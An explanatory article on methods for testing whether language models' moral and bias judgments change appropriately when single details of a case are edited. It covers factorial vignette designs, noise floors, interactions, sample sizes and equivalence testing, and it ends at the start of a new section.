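# Testing whether language model judgments shift appropriately when only context changes

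## What it means for a judgment to respond to the right facts

People now ask large language models not only for information but also for judgments, such as whether a colleague behaved badly or which of two applicants to interview. Some tests of these judgments change a single detail of a case and compare the model's verdicts on the two versions. The verdict should change, or at least become more or less likely, if the detail matters morally, and stay the same if it is irrelevant. This method comes from the social sciences, where researchers had long used it to study survey respondents, landlords and employers.

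### Two errors and four profiles

Suppose a model answers no to this invented case: "On Tuesday a doctor told a patient's brother about the patient's diagnosis. The patient had not agreed to this. Did the doctor act acceptably?" An experimenter then makes two separate edits. One changes the second sentence so that the patient had agreed, and the other changes only Tuesday to Thursday. The first edit should change the answer to yes because medical confidentiality is largely about consent, while the day of the week is irrelevant and should not affect the answer.

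A model can err by keeping its verdict when a relevant fact changes, or by changing its verdict when an irrelevant fact changes. It can make either error alone, both, or neither.

| Profile | When consent changes | When the day changes |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the right fact only | Verdict moves | Verdict stays |
| Responds to both facts | Verdict moves | Verdict moves |
| Responds to neither fact | Verdict stays | Verdict stays |
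| Responds to the wrong fact only | Verdict stays | Verdict moves |

Direction counts as well. A model that condemned the doctor only after the patient had agreed would be moving, but the wrong way.

An invariance test makes a change that should not matter and checks that the answer stays the same, but it is not enough on its own. A model that answers "not acceptable" to everything would score 100 out of 100 on pairs of cases that differ only in the day, but zero on a hundred pairs that differ in consent, because it never allows a disclosure. Testing only relevant changes is not enough either, since a model whose answer flipped at any edit would look perfectly sensitive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests 22 models on dilemmas with changes known to sway people, and lists the absence of morally irrelevant changes among its limitations. Without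 that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model is responding to the new fact or would respond to any new wording.

### Why acceptable verdicts are not enough

Many published tests score each verdict separately. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels or expert opinions. Only 28 looked at whether judgments were consistent across similar cases or repeated queries. If most of the cases in a test describe wrongs and each verdict is scored separately, a model that condemned everything would do well.

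In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). A model can perform well without being competent because its training text already contains the standard test questions and commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want unfamiliar cases, including some designed to defeat guesswork. Their own example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want every test question to have details that can be changed, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine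 if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

Haas and colleagues give a largely practical reason to care about the basis of a verdict even when the verdict is good. They regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A system that helped to allocate donor organs would constantly meet cases nobody had tested, and a good score earned for the wrong reasons gives little assurance that it would handle them well.

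Snoswell and colleagues reach a similar position by drawing on John Rawls's political philosophy. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so there is often no single correct verdict to score against. They would instead ask whether a model behaves like a reasonable agent, which stays within an acceptable range of verdicts, justifies them adequately, treats morally similar situations consistently and makes only reasonable mistakes. Matched cases test consistency directly. They also partly test justification, because a model that cites missing consent as its reason should answer differently once the patient has consented. None of the 69 papers investigated whether a model's stated justification was the actual basis for its verdict.

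Editing a case and comparing the verdicts can rule out a constant answer, or the recall of one famous case, but it does not reveal the process that produced the verdicts. Short cases also make the task easier. Snoswell and colleagues complain that almost every test gives the model a tidy story in which the experimenter has already picked out what matters, which they estimate is 99% of the work. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested this problem experimentally in *Discerning What Matters*. MINT Lab, the research group to which several of them belong, reports the results in its overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*. On ethical cases from existing datasets, the models generally outperformed non-expert humans, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five dimensions. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail and avoided morally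 loaded language. On these, several models did significantly worse than the humans. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and their successors may do better. Even so, a model that gives consent its proper weight in a three-sentence story may overlook it in a forty-page medical file.

### Vignettes, factorial designs and audits

The story of the doctor is a vignette, a short written case that a human or model respondent judges. A factor is a feature that the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it can take. Consent is a factor with two levels, given and withheld. A factorial design varies two or more factors independently. Crossing consent with two days of the week yields four vignettes, and the experimenter can use the answers to separate the effect of consent from the effect of the day. The experimenter can also check for an interaction, which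 here would mean that consent matters more on one day than on the other.

Even six factors with three levels each produce 729 vignettes, far too many for one person to rate. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* (Atzmüller and Steiner, 2010) discusses the two usual remedies, which are to give each respondent a random subset or to select the subsets systematically. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, so the main limit is cost.

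The sociologist Peter H. Rossi pioneered the use of such designs in surveys. Jasso (2020), in *Factorial survey*, traces the idea to Rossi's adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, whose comments on Rossi's dissertation discussed showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi then combined the control of a factorial experiment with the richness of a social survey. He aimed to recover what Jasso calls the equations inside people's heads, meaning the weights people give to different facts when they judge what someone deserves or owes.

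Edgar Treischl and Tobias Wolbring date the method's introduction to 1974 in their review for Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer's special issue *Vignette Analysis* (2022). They found only a few papers a year until 2006 and a marked rise afterwards. In one of their sample vignettes, from a study of anti-smoking norms, a Mr Müller stops for a beer in a top-class restaurant that prohibits smoking and where nobody else smokes, and he smokes for most of his visit. Such details vary between versions. Treischl and Wolbring also note that researchers have not resolved how well answers about hypothetical situations predict behaviour.

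Audit studies avoid that problem by testing real decisions. *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) describes them as field experiments in which a researcher randomises one or more characteristics of real or invented individuals, sends those individuals out, and measures the effect on an outcome. In the most common form, a decision-maker receives matched cases that differ in one cue, meaning the words or appearance that signal a characteristic such as race.

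In *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, Oh and Yinger (2015) report that the earliest published account of a housing audit they could find concerns New York in 1953 and 1954. A Black tester or couple asked a real estate broker about apartments of a certain type. A white tester then went to the same office with an identical request. The organisers visited 27 firms this way and found discrimination at 22. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development directed the first nationwide audit.

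Correspondence audits use letters or emails instead of visitors. Oh and Yinger trace them to a 1970 study of racial discrimination in British employment, and Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan later ran a well-known version with résumés. A large advantage of written audits is that researchers can randomly assign the name on each letter. They can't randomly assign a live tester's race, and the tester may differ from a partner in other ways too. Audits of language models are also written. Gaddis notes that some researchers send each employer or landlord only one letter to avoid arousing suspicion. Researchers can give both letters to the same language model, because a model that reads each one in a fresh session has no record of the other.

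### A verdict as a probability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce yes on one run and no on the next. A model's answer to a vignette is therefore a probability, which researchers estimate by asking repeatedly. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers per scenario from each model by asking ten times with each combination of three question wordings and two orders of the options. If 15 of the 60 answers favoured breaking the moral rule at stake, the estimate would be 0.25. The effect of an edit is the difference between the estimates with and without it.

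Single runs can mislead. Suppose a model approves of the doctor 70% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt will then disagree in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). This rate of disagreement is the noise floor, and swapping Tuesday for Thursday counts against the model only if it changes answers more often than that. A relevant fact can matter without reversing the usual verdict. Consent might raise the approval rate from 5% to 40%, in which case most answers would still be no. Whether that increase is large enough depends on how much consent ought to count, which can't be determined by collecting more samples.

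### Who decides what is relevant

Snoswell and colleagues loosely define morally relevant features as the aspects of a situation that should reasonably affect what to do. Experimenters still have to decide which aspects those are, and they can draw on four sources.

Law, or the stated rule of a task, is the most definite source for deciding which facts are relevant. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and an audit of hiring decisions can use that list as its irrelevant features. A hospital's triage rule could supply a similar list for a narrower task. But law doesn't cover most everyday moral questions, and a task rule can itself be unjust.

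Moral theory covers more cases but is less settled. Sauter and Schirmer give the example of a person who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but would do so for their own child. A strictly impartial theory gives the family tie no weight in itself, while a theory that recognises special duties to relatives gives it a good deal. An experimenter who adopts either theory therefore decides in advance which models will look competent.

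Surveys of people offer a way to avoid that choice. Sauter and Schirmer took their three kinds of change (explicit consequences, vivid suffering and closeness to the victim) from moral psychology, then checked them with 132 participants on 20 scenarios. But a survey measures what moves people, which includes things they would reject on reflection. A mention of "terrified screams" may sway a reader without adding any reason to act. Sauter and Schirmer therefore leave open how far such sensitivity is desirable in a model. Snoswell and colleagues add that different ways of combining many people's judgments give different results, and that the combined view can be inconsistent even when each individual's is not.

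Expert agreement is the remaining source. For Chiu, Lee and colleagues' *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging a model's reasoning on 1,000 scenarios. Experts can often agree that an answer should consider consent even when they disagree about the verdict, so their agreement is better suited to identifying relevant facts than to determining right answers. The worry is that the experts may represent only some cultures. Almost all the theoretical frameworks in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues came from Western philosophy and psychology, and Haas and colleagues suggest that a global effort may be needed to develop culturally specific tests.

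All four sources agree about consent and the day of the week, so a test built on such features is well justified. When the sources disagree, as they do about the family tie, an experiment can still measure how much a model's judgment changes, but calling that change right or wrong requires further argument.

### The particularist objection

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can draw up a list of relevant features. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines particularism as the view that an action's moral status depends on how the relevant features combine in the particular context, not on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* presents W. D. Ross as a particularist about what one ought to do overall, but a generalist about the considerations that feed into that decision. Jonathan Dancy goes further and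 holds that the same consideration can count for an action in one context and against it in another. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* illustrates Dancy's view with the example of lying. The fact that a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but may count in favour of making it in a bluffing game.

Which facts matter in the doctor's case can also change. If the patient's consent expired on Wednesday, the judgment would depend on whether the disclosure happened on Tuesday or Thursday. If a court had ordered the disclosure, consent might hardly matter.

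This threatens the method of matched cases itself, as an older dispute about euthanasia shows. *The Significance of Value Additivity* recounts an argument by James Rachels about two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing to help. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself here, and therefore none in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objected that such arguments rely on the unstated assumption that value is additive, with each factor contributing the same amount regardless of the other factors present. If value is not additive, a finding from one matched pair may not hold for another.

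The objection is sound against any claim that a feature is relevant everywhere, but a test needs only a more limited claim. Within a narrow task, the experimenter can fix the background (no court order, no time limit on the consent) and claim only that consent matters in these cases and the day does not. A particularist can accept that, because it is a claim about one configuration of facts. Some particularists also accept that certain considerations always count the same way. Cullity, in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, defends a weak particularism of this kind, on which only some considerations can count in favor in one case and against in another.

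A factorial design can even test the context-dependence. The experimenter adds the court order as another factor, predicts that consent will matter less when the order is present, and checks whether the model's answers match. But the reply limits the conclusions to the kind of case tested. Cases about medical secrets show only whether a model handles consent well in that setting, and a test on sexual consent or consent to surgery would need its own argument about which facts are relevant.

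## How a factorial test measures the effect of a single change

Suppose a model judges the doctor's disclosure permissible in a story where the patient had agreed to it. The agreement affected that judgment only if the model would have answered differently, or given the same answer less often, in an otherwise identical story without the agreement. Statisticians call the answers to the two versions potential outcomes and define the effect of the change as the difference between them.

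A human respondent can give an independent answer to only one of the two versions, because reading the first can influence their answer to the second. Survey researchers therefore assign the versions to people at random and compare the average answers. A language model can answer each version in a separate session, so the experimenter can directly compare its probabilities of answering "permissible" for the two versions.

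### The main effect

A case has many features besides the edited one, and the effect of consent may vary with all of them. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) proposed a now-standard way to summarise such effects. In conjoint analysis, a method related to the factorial survey, people rate or choose between profiles with several randomly varied attributes. In one of their experiments, 311 people chose between imaginary US presidential candidates who differed in eight attributes, including religion, income and military service.

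The effect of income on these choices has a definition in three steps. Take a rich candidate with a certain set of other attributes, facing a certain opponent, and find the probability that respondents choose the rich candidate. Subtract the probability that they choose a poor but otherwise identical candidate against the same opponent. Then repeat this for every other combination of attributes and average the differences. Hainmueller and colleagues named the result the average marginal component effect, and it is the same thing as a main effect. In symbols, let Y(x, z) be the probability of a given answer when the factor of interest has level x and the other factors have levels z. The main effect of changing x₀ to x₁ is

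Σ [Y(x₁, z) − Y(x₀, z)] × w(z),

where the sum runs over all combinations z, and w(z) is the weight of each combination, with the weights adding up to 1.

Researchers don't need an answer for every combination. The candidate experiment had 186,624 possible profiles, and the respondents rated only 3,466. If the experimenter draws each attribute independently at random, the average answer for all rich candidates minus the average for all poor ones is an unbiased estimate of the main effect. This requires no assumption about how respondents decide, which helps with language models because nobody knows whether a model is weighing considerations, following a rule or matching patterns.

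A factorial test requires that earlier questions don't influence later answers and that the order of the profiles within a question makes no difference. Asking a language model each question in a separate session meets the first condition. The second can fail whenever a model compares several cases at once. Random assignment of features matters just as much. *MoCa* (2023) estimated main effects for language models from stories taken from earlier psychology experiments, and acknowledged that this selection might have biased the estimates, because features that happen to occur together in a collection of stories are hard to separate. Sauter and Schirmer instead edited each base scenario, so the average shift they report for each kind of edit is a main effect in Hainmueller and colleagues' sense.

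### A worked example

Cross consent with the patient's name, which is either A or B, and suppose a model answers "permissible" with these probabilities:

| | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Consent | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Consent raises the probability by 0.80 for patient A and by 0.60 for patient B, so its main effect is the average, 0.70. Changing the name from A to B has no effect without consent and lowers the probability by 0.20 with consent, so the main effect of the name is −0.10. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of consent, 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, which is also the difference between the two effects of the name.

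In this example, consent shifts the judgment in the right direction, but the name also affects it when the patient has consented. An invariance test that swapped names only in the no-consent cases would have missed the name's effect. The main effect of −0.10 is misleading if taken literally, because no case in the table shows a difference of that size.

These averages weight both levels of the other factor equally, but other weights are possible and can change the result. If 95% of the disclosures that a hospital asks the model about have the patient's consent, the average effect of the name at that hospital is −0.19. If only 5% do, it is −0.01. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong reason to use others. They also want researchers to state and justify their weights, since a careless or dishonest analyst could pick weights that exaggerate an effect.

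In a regression with an interaction term, the coding of the factor levels determines which effect a coefficient measures. Analysts often code the levels of each factor as 0 and 1. The coefficient on the name is then the name's effect when consent equals 0, which is zero in this example, and a hasty reader would conclude that the model ignores names. Coding the levels as −0.5 and +0.5 gives the main effect of −0.10 instead. When factors have more than two levels, the relative sizes of conventional interactions also depend on which level is the baseline. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* proposes an alternative measure that does not depend on the baseline.

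A main effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a factor has no influence. If name B lowered the probability by 0.20 with consent and raised it by 0.20 without, the main effect would be zero even though the name mattered in both conditions. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) makes this point about conjoint studies and recommends first asking whether a factor matters in any way. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* (Montgomery, Peters and Little, 2003) advises reporting the cells separately when an effect changes direction like this, because the main effects will almost certainly mislead.

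### Interactions depend on the scale

Suppose an edit raises the probability of "permissible" from 0.50 to 0.60 in one kind of case and from 0.90 to 0.94 in another. The first rise is 10 percentage points and the second is 4. But many statistical models measure effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of "permissible". In the first kind of case the odds go from 1 to 1.5, a rise of 0.41 in log-odds. In the second they go from 9 to 15.7, a rise of 0.55. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the scale, because the edit has a larger effect on the first kind of case in probability but on the second in log-odds.

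Whether to use probabilities or log-odds depends on the question. Probabilities suit a question about consequences, such as how many more patients a change in wording would affect. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly an edit influences a judgment, because a probability that starts at 0.90 has little room to rise. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added sentences favouring one option to moral dilemmas and reported the shifts on both scales in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*.

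Log-odds are infinite when a model always gives the same answer, because the estimated probability is then 0 or 1. The usual remedy, which Blandfort and colleagues adopt, is to add 0.5 to both the yes and no counts. A model that answers yes 10 times out of 10 then gets log-odds of 3.0, but one that answers yes 60 times out of 60 gets 4.8. For such a model, the measured size of an effect depends partly on the number of samples.

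Some interactions appear on both scales. If an edit has an effect in only one of two conditions, or has opposite effects in the two, no change of scale can make the effects equal. The effect of the name in the worked example differs in this way. If the two effects have the same direction but different sizes, the interaction may appear on only one scale, so a claim that a model is "more sensitive" to consent in one setting should specify the scale.

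### Why interactions need larger samples

If the effect of consent is d₁ for patient A and d₂ for patient B, the main effect is (d₁ + d₂)/2 and the interaction is d₂ − d₁. When the errors in the two estimates are independent, their sum and difference have the same standard error. Since the main effect is half the sum, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. An interaction as large as a main effect therefore needs four times the sample for the same relative precision. One half as large needs sixteen times the sample, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Gelman regards half as a reasonable default, since it describes an effect that varies between groups but stays fairly stable, such as 25 in one group and 15 in the other. An interaction twice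 as large as the main effect needs no extra data. Montgomery and colleagues give the corresponding numbers for a medical trial designed to detect main effects of 0.3 standard deviations:

| Size of interaction | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| Twice the main effect | 664 |
| Equal to the main effect | 2,656 |
| Half the main effect | 10,624 |

In the worked example, the interaction of −0.20 is twice the main effect of the name, so a sample that can detect one can detect the other. With 100 answers in each of the four cells, the standard errors are about 0.035 for the main effects and 0.069 for the interaction. Both the name effect and the interaction are then nearly three standard errors from zero. But the interaction is small compared with the main effect of consent, and estimating it with the same relative precision as that effect would take 49 times as many answers. The sample size needed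 therefore depends on whether an interaction eliminates an effect or only weakens it, which is why *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* bases its recommended sample sizes on the shape of the interaction.

A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size, because only an overestimate is large enough to reach significance. Gelman adds that researchers who don't find a main effect often look for interactions instead, and if they test enough of them, one is likely to appear significant by chance. Failing to find an interaction is also weak evidence that none exists, unless the study was large enough to detect it.

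### Full and fractional designs

A full factorial design uses every combination of levels, so five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 cells. Each main effect is estimated from all 32 cells by comparing 16 with the other 16, so adding a factor doesn't make the estimates of the other factors' effects less precise. According to *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, the protocol of a trial of five forms of support for people with HIV, 512 participants would be enough to test all five in one factorial experiment. Five separate experiments would need 2,560.

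That trial also used a fractional factorial design to halve the number of cells from 32 to 16. A researcher could do the same with the doctor's case, using five factors: consent, the patient's name, the day of the week, whether a court ordered the disclosure, and whether the person the doctor told was a brother or an employer. The researcher would code one level of each factor as +1 and the other as −1, and keep only the 16 vignettes in which the five codes multiply to +1.

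In all 16 vignettes, the code for the name equals the product of the other four codes. Comparing the two names therefore also compares the vignettes where that product is +1 with those where it is −1, which is how one would measure the four-way interaction of consent, day, court order and recipient. No analysis of these 16 vignettes can separate the effect of the name from this interaction, so statisticians call the two effects aliased. Each two-way interaction is likewise aliased with a three-way interaction. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* explains that in a trial with seven components, the effect researchers observe for one component is the sum of its main effect and the interactions aliased with it.

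Letting the day vary freely and keeping the 16 vignettes in which the other four codes multiply to +1 would be a worse choice. The interaction between consent and the name would then be aliased with the interaction between the court order and the recipient. If a court order makes a model's judgments more favorable to telling an employer but makes no difference for telling a brother, the effect of consent could appear to depend on the patient's name. *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs*, an online statistics text, works through such a design and shows that the two interactions have identical codes in all 16 runs.

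Researchers grade fractions by their resolution. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, explains that a resolution 3 design confounds main effects with two-way interactions. A resolution 4 design separates main effects from two-way interactions but confounds some two-way interactions with each other. The worse choice of 16 cells has resolution 4, while the better choice has resolution 5, which avoids both problems.

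Every fractional design assumes that higher-order interactions are small. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* calls this the sparsity-of-effects principle and uses it to justify testing 32 of 64 versions of a feedback report for clinicians. The assumption is harder to justify in ethics, where particularism predicts high-order interactions. A model may also have learned to respond to odd combinations of factors that no theory predicts.

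With human participants, the savings can be worth that risk. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) recommends choosing a design by weighing scientific aims against cost. For language models, the full design is usually the better choice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, paid 66 cents for 3,120 answers from GPT-4.1 mini, so leaving out 16 short vignettes would save almost nothing. Fractional designs, or random draws from all the cells, become useful when there are ten or more factors or when each case is a long document.

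Some combinations make no sense and must be excluded. In a second experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues barred immigrants without at least two years of college from appearing as doctors or research scientists. Effects for the excluded combinations cannot be estimated, and the analysis must compare remaining combinations that are otherwise alike.

A design can also become fractional by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether five models treated job, loan and emergency-room cases differently according to the person's name. Their main experiment paired every application with every name. A smaller follow-up with reworded instructions did not, and its rule for assigning names gave the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 points out of 5, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white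 names. One rewording therefore seemed to penalize Black names by 0.32 points. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

### The noise floor

For a model that answers yes with probability p, the noise floor is 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, an experimenter who ran each version of a case once would see 18% of verdicts flip even if the edit had no effect. The floor is about 2% at p = 0.99 and reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5.

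Even when an edit has an effect, it can be hard to see in flip rates. If an edit changes the probability from p to q, single runs of the two versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For the name in the worked example, with consent, p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, so 34% of pairs disagree. But two runs with name A disagree 18% of the time and two runs with name B disagree 42% of the time, an average of 30%. The excess is only 4 percentage points, and in general it equals (p − q)². If the baseline is reruns of the original version alone, the excess can be zero. When p = 0.5, half of all pairs disagree whatever q is, so a shift from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the flip rate at 50%.

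Comparing the estimated probabilities avoids this problem. Flip rates are still useful for showing how often a user would get a different verdict, provided the noise floor appears beside them. Researchers can also do as Sauter and Schirmer do and count a flip only when the usual answer changes, which happens when the probability crosses 0.5. That removes most of the noise but misses a change from 0.95 to 0.55.

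Measuring the noise floor requires running each prompt repeatedly, because the overall approval rate doesn't determine it. A model that approves 90% of the time overall might approve each case in 90% of runs. Two runs of the same prompt would then disagree 18% of the time, so the noise floor would be 18%. Or the model might always approve nine cases out of ten and never approve the tenth, in which case the floor would be zero.

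Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable word each time, reduces the noise but doesn't reliably remove it. Young and Matthews cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models configured to be deterministic. In their own audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews measured the noise floor by comparing answers to identical prompts. Where the provider allowed it, they also gave both versions of a case the same seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Two versions with the same seed share some of their randomness and should disagree less often, so a floor measured across different seeds would be too high for comparing them. Young and Matthews therefore also compared the versions across different seeds.

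Blandfort and colleagues measured noise in choice rates rather than in individual answers. They reran every unedited condition and found that the rates changed by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A 2-point shift after an edit could therefore be noise, but a 15-point shift would be hard to attribute to chance.

### Averaging over wording and option order

Repeated runs can't remove a bias that is the same every time. Suppose a model would call a disclosure permissible 60% of the time, but whichever answer is listed first gains 10 percentage points. The model will say "permissible" 70% of the time when that option comes first and 50% when it comes second. An experimenter who listed it first in the consent version and second in the other would find a 20-point effect even if consent had no effect. Using each order equally often in both versions removes this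 error. Blandfort and colleagues do this by presenting each pair of options four times in each order. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four applicants and found that being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 of a rank. They rotated the applicants so that each racial group appeared equally often in each position.

The question should also be phrased in several ways. A model may approve of the same act at different rates when asked "Is this permissible?" and "Did the doctor do wrong?", and a result from one phrasing may not hold for the other. Averaging over several phrasings makes the estimated effect depend less on any one of them, though it still depends on which phrasings were included.

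However, averages can hide strange behaviour. When the option orders are balanced, a model that always picks the first option scores 0.5, the same as a model that is undecided between the two answers. The remedy is to treat order and phrasing as additional factors and report their effects and interactions. If consent raises approval by 70 points under one phrasing and by 5 under another, the average of 37.5 describes the model poorly.

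### Scenarios as the unit of generalisation

Suppose an experimenter writes 20 scenarios, each in one version with consent and one without, and collects 60 answers to each version. That makes 2,400 answers but still only 20 scenarios. Collecting more answers would show more precisely how the model handles those 20 scenarios, but would add no information about how it handles any other scenario.

The effect of consent probably varies from story to story. Write τ for the standard deviation of that variation, S for the number of scenarios and v for the sampling variance of the estimated effect in one scenario. The standard error of the average effect is then √((τ² + v)/S). Extra runs reduce v but leave τ alone. If τ is 0.15 and the model's answers are split about evenly, three possible designs compare as follows:

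| Scenarios | Answers per version | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 2,400 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 600 | 24,000 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 6 | 2,400 | 0.023 |

Using ten times as many runs barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original number of runs over ten times as many scenarios cuts it by about 40%. An analyst who treated the 2,400 answers in the first design as independent would report a standard error of 0.020, about half the correct figure, and would find many effects that don't exist beyond those scenarios.

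Conjoint studies with human respondents have the same problem, because one respondent's answers resemble each other. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore adjust their standard errors for clustering by respondent. A test of a single language model has only one respondent, so the analyst clusters by scenario instead. A simple method is the cluster bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and recalculates the effect each time. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the particular scenarios.

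Using very few scenarios limits how strong the evidence can be. Young and Matthews wrote six pain cases for their audit. Their significance test measures how often randomly reversing the signs of the differences between patients would produce a result as extreme as the real one. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs, and at least two of those are as extreme as the observed pattern, so the p-value can't go below 2/64, or 0.031, however many times the models answer. For this reason, they relied mainly on a second set of 50 cases.

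Mixed-effects models deal with several sources of variation at once. A simple one for the doctor's case is

approval = a + b × consent + uₛ + vₛ × consent + error,

where b is the average effect of consent. The term uₛ, a random intercept, allows scenario s to attract more or less approval overall. The term vₛ, a random slope, allows consent to matter more in some scenarios than in others. Leaving out the random slope amounts to assuming that consent has the same effect everywhere, which can make the interval around b too narrow.

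Vohra and Ravikiran used mixed-effects models with random intercepts for the underlying application, the name and the group of applicants that a model ranked together. Adding random slopes hardly changed their estimates. But when they added four times as much ranking data, one fit gave an interval five times wider than the original, because it attributed the variation to individual names, which overlap with race. They switched to a simpler regression with errors clustered by group of applicants for all the ranking data in that comparison.

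The choice of language models limits the conclusions too. Pooled results from five models describe those five, however many scenarios each of them answered.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A factorial experiment with several models, domains and factors tests for many effects. If none of them is real and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 36 independent tests will produce at least one false alarm about 84% of the time.

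The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm. With seven comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next smallest below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. With six cases, the lowest p-value Young and Matthews could get was 0.031, so none of their results could pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the effects a study reports as real, which suits a broad search better than a decision about one specific effect. Young and Matthews applied Holm to the seven comparisons within each test and Benjamini-Hochberg to all 1,386 comparisons in their second study.

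Corrections work only if the researcher counts every comparison, including those left out of the published paper. Choosing the main test before collecting data makes the count easier to trust. Vohra and Ravikiran chose one primary test in advance, corrected 36 planned contrasts together, and reported later additions separately.

### Showing that an effect is small

An invariance test passes when it finds no effect, so a model can pass because the test had too few answers to detect one. Researchers therefore report the smallest effect they could have detected. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, this is about 2.8 standard errors. With 100 answers per cell, the smallest detectable main effect in the worked example is about 0.097, so the name effect of −0.10 would be only just large enough to detect.

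An equivalence test starts from the assumption that an effect is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no effect. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that margin. An effect can therefore be statistically significant and still count as equivalent to zero. If the interval for a name effect runs from −0.03 to −0.01 and the margin is 0.05, the model does respond to the name, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin.

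Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking data show how much evidence such a test can require. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported differences between racial groups of up to 0.067 of a rank, and they used that figure as their margin for hiring. Their first 150 groups of applicants showed no significant difference between Black and white names, but a penalty of up to 0.174 was still possible. After they added 600 more groups, that limit fell to 0.052, which is within the margin. They decided to add the data after seeing the first estimate, so the result is somewhat weaker than one from a sample size fixed in advance. They did not add data for lending and triage, where a penalty of 0.067 remained possible.

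Researchers have to set the margin by judging which differences matter, because no statistical method can determine it. Young and Matthews accepted differences of up to one point on a 10-point pain scale, half the change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. They admitted that this was generous for a comparison between groups and added margins of half a point and a quarter of a point. The number of decisions also matters, since a gap of 2 percentage points across a million hiring decisions affects 20,000 applicants.

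Planted disparities check whether the analysis could have found an effect at all. The researcher inserts a difference of known size and sees whether the method recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings:

| Planted difference (ranks) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

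The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the two smallest can't be distinguished from zero. The method was therefore reliable for differences of 0.25 or more but not for those as small as 0.067, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

Planting a difference in the rankings tests whether the statistical analysis can detect it, but not whether the models picked up the relevant details of the cases. If a model never registered that a name suggested a particular race, the analysis could recover every planted difference and the experiment would still not show how the model treats race. Including a relevant factor, such as consent, in the same vignettes gives some protection. If consent has the expected large effect and the name has none, the model's answers at least depended on the story. Young and Matthews made a similar check by measuring how much of the variation in pain ratings came from differences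 between the medical cases. Neither check proves that the model registered the name.

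## Whether an edited text changes only what it is meant to change

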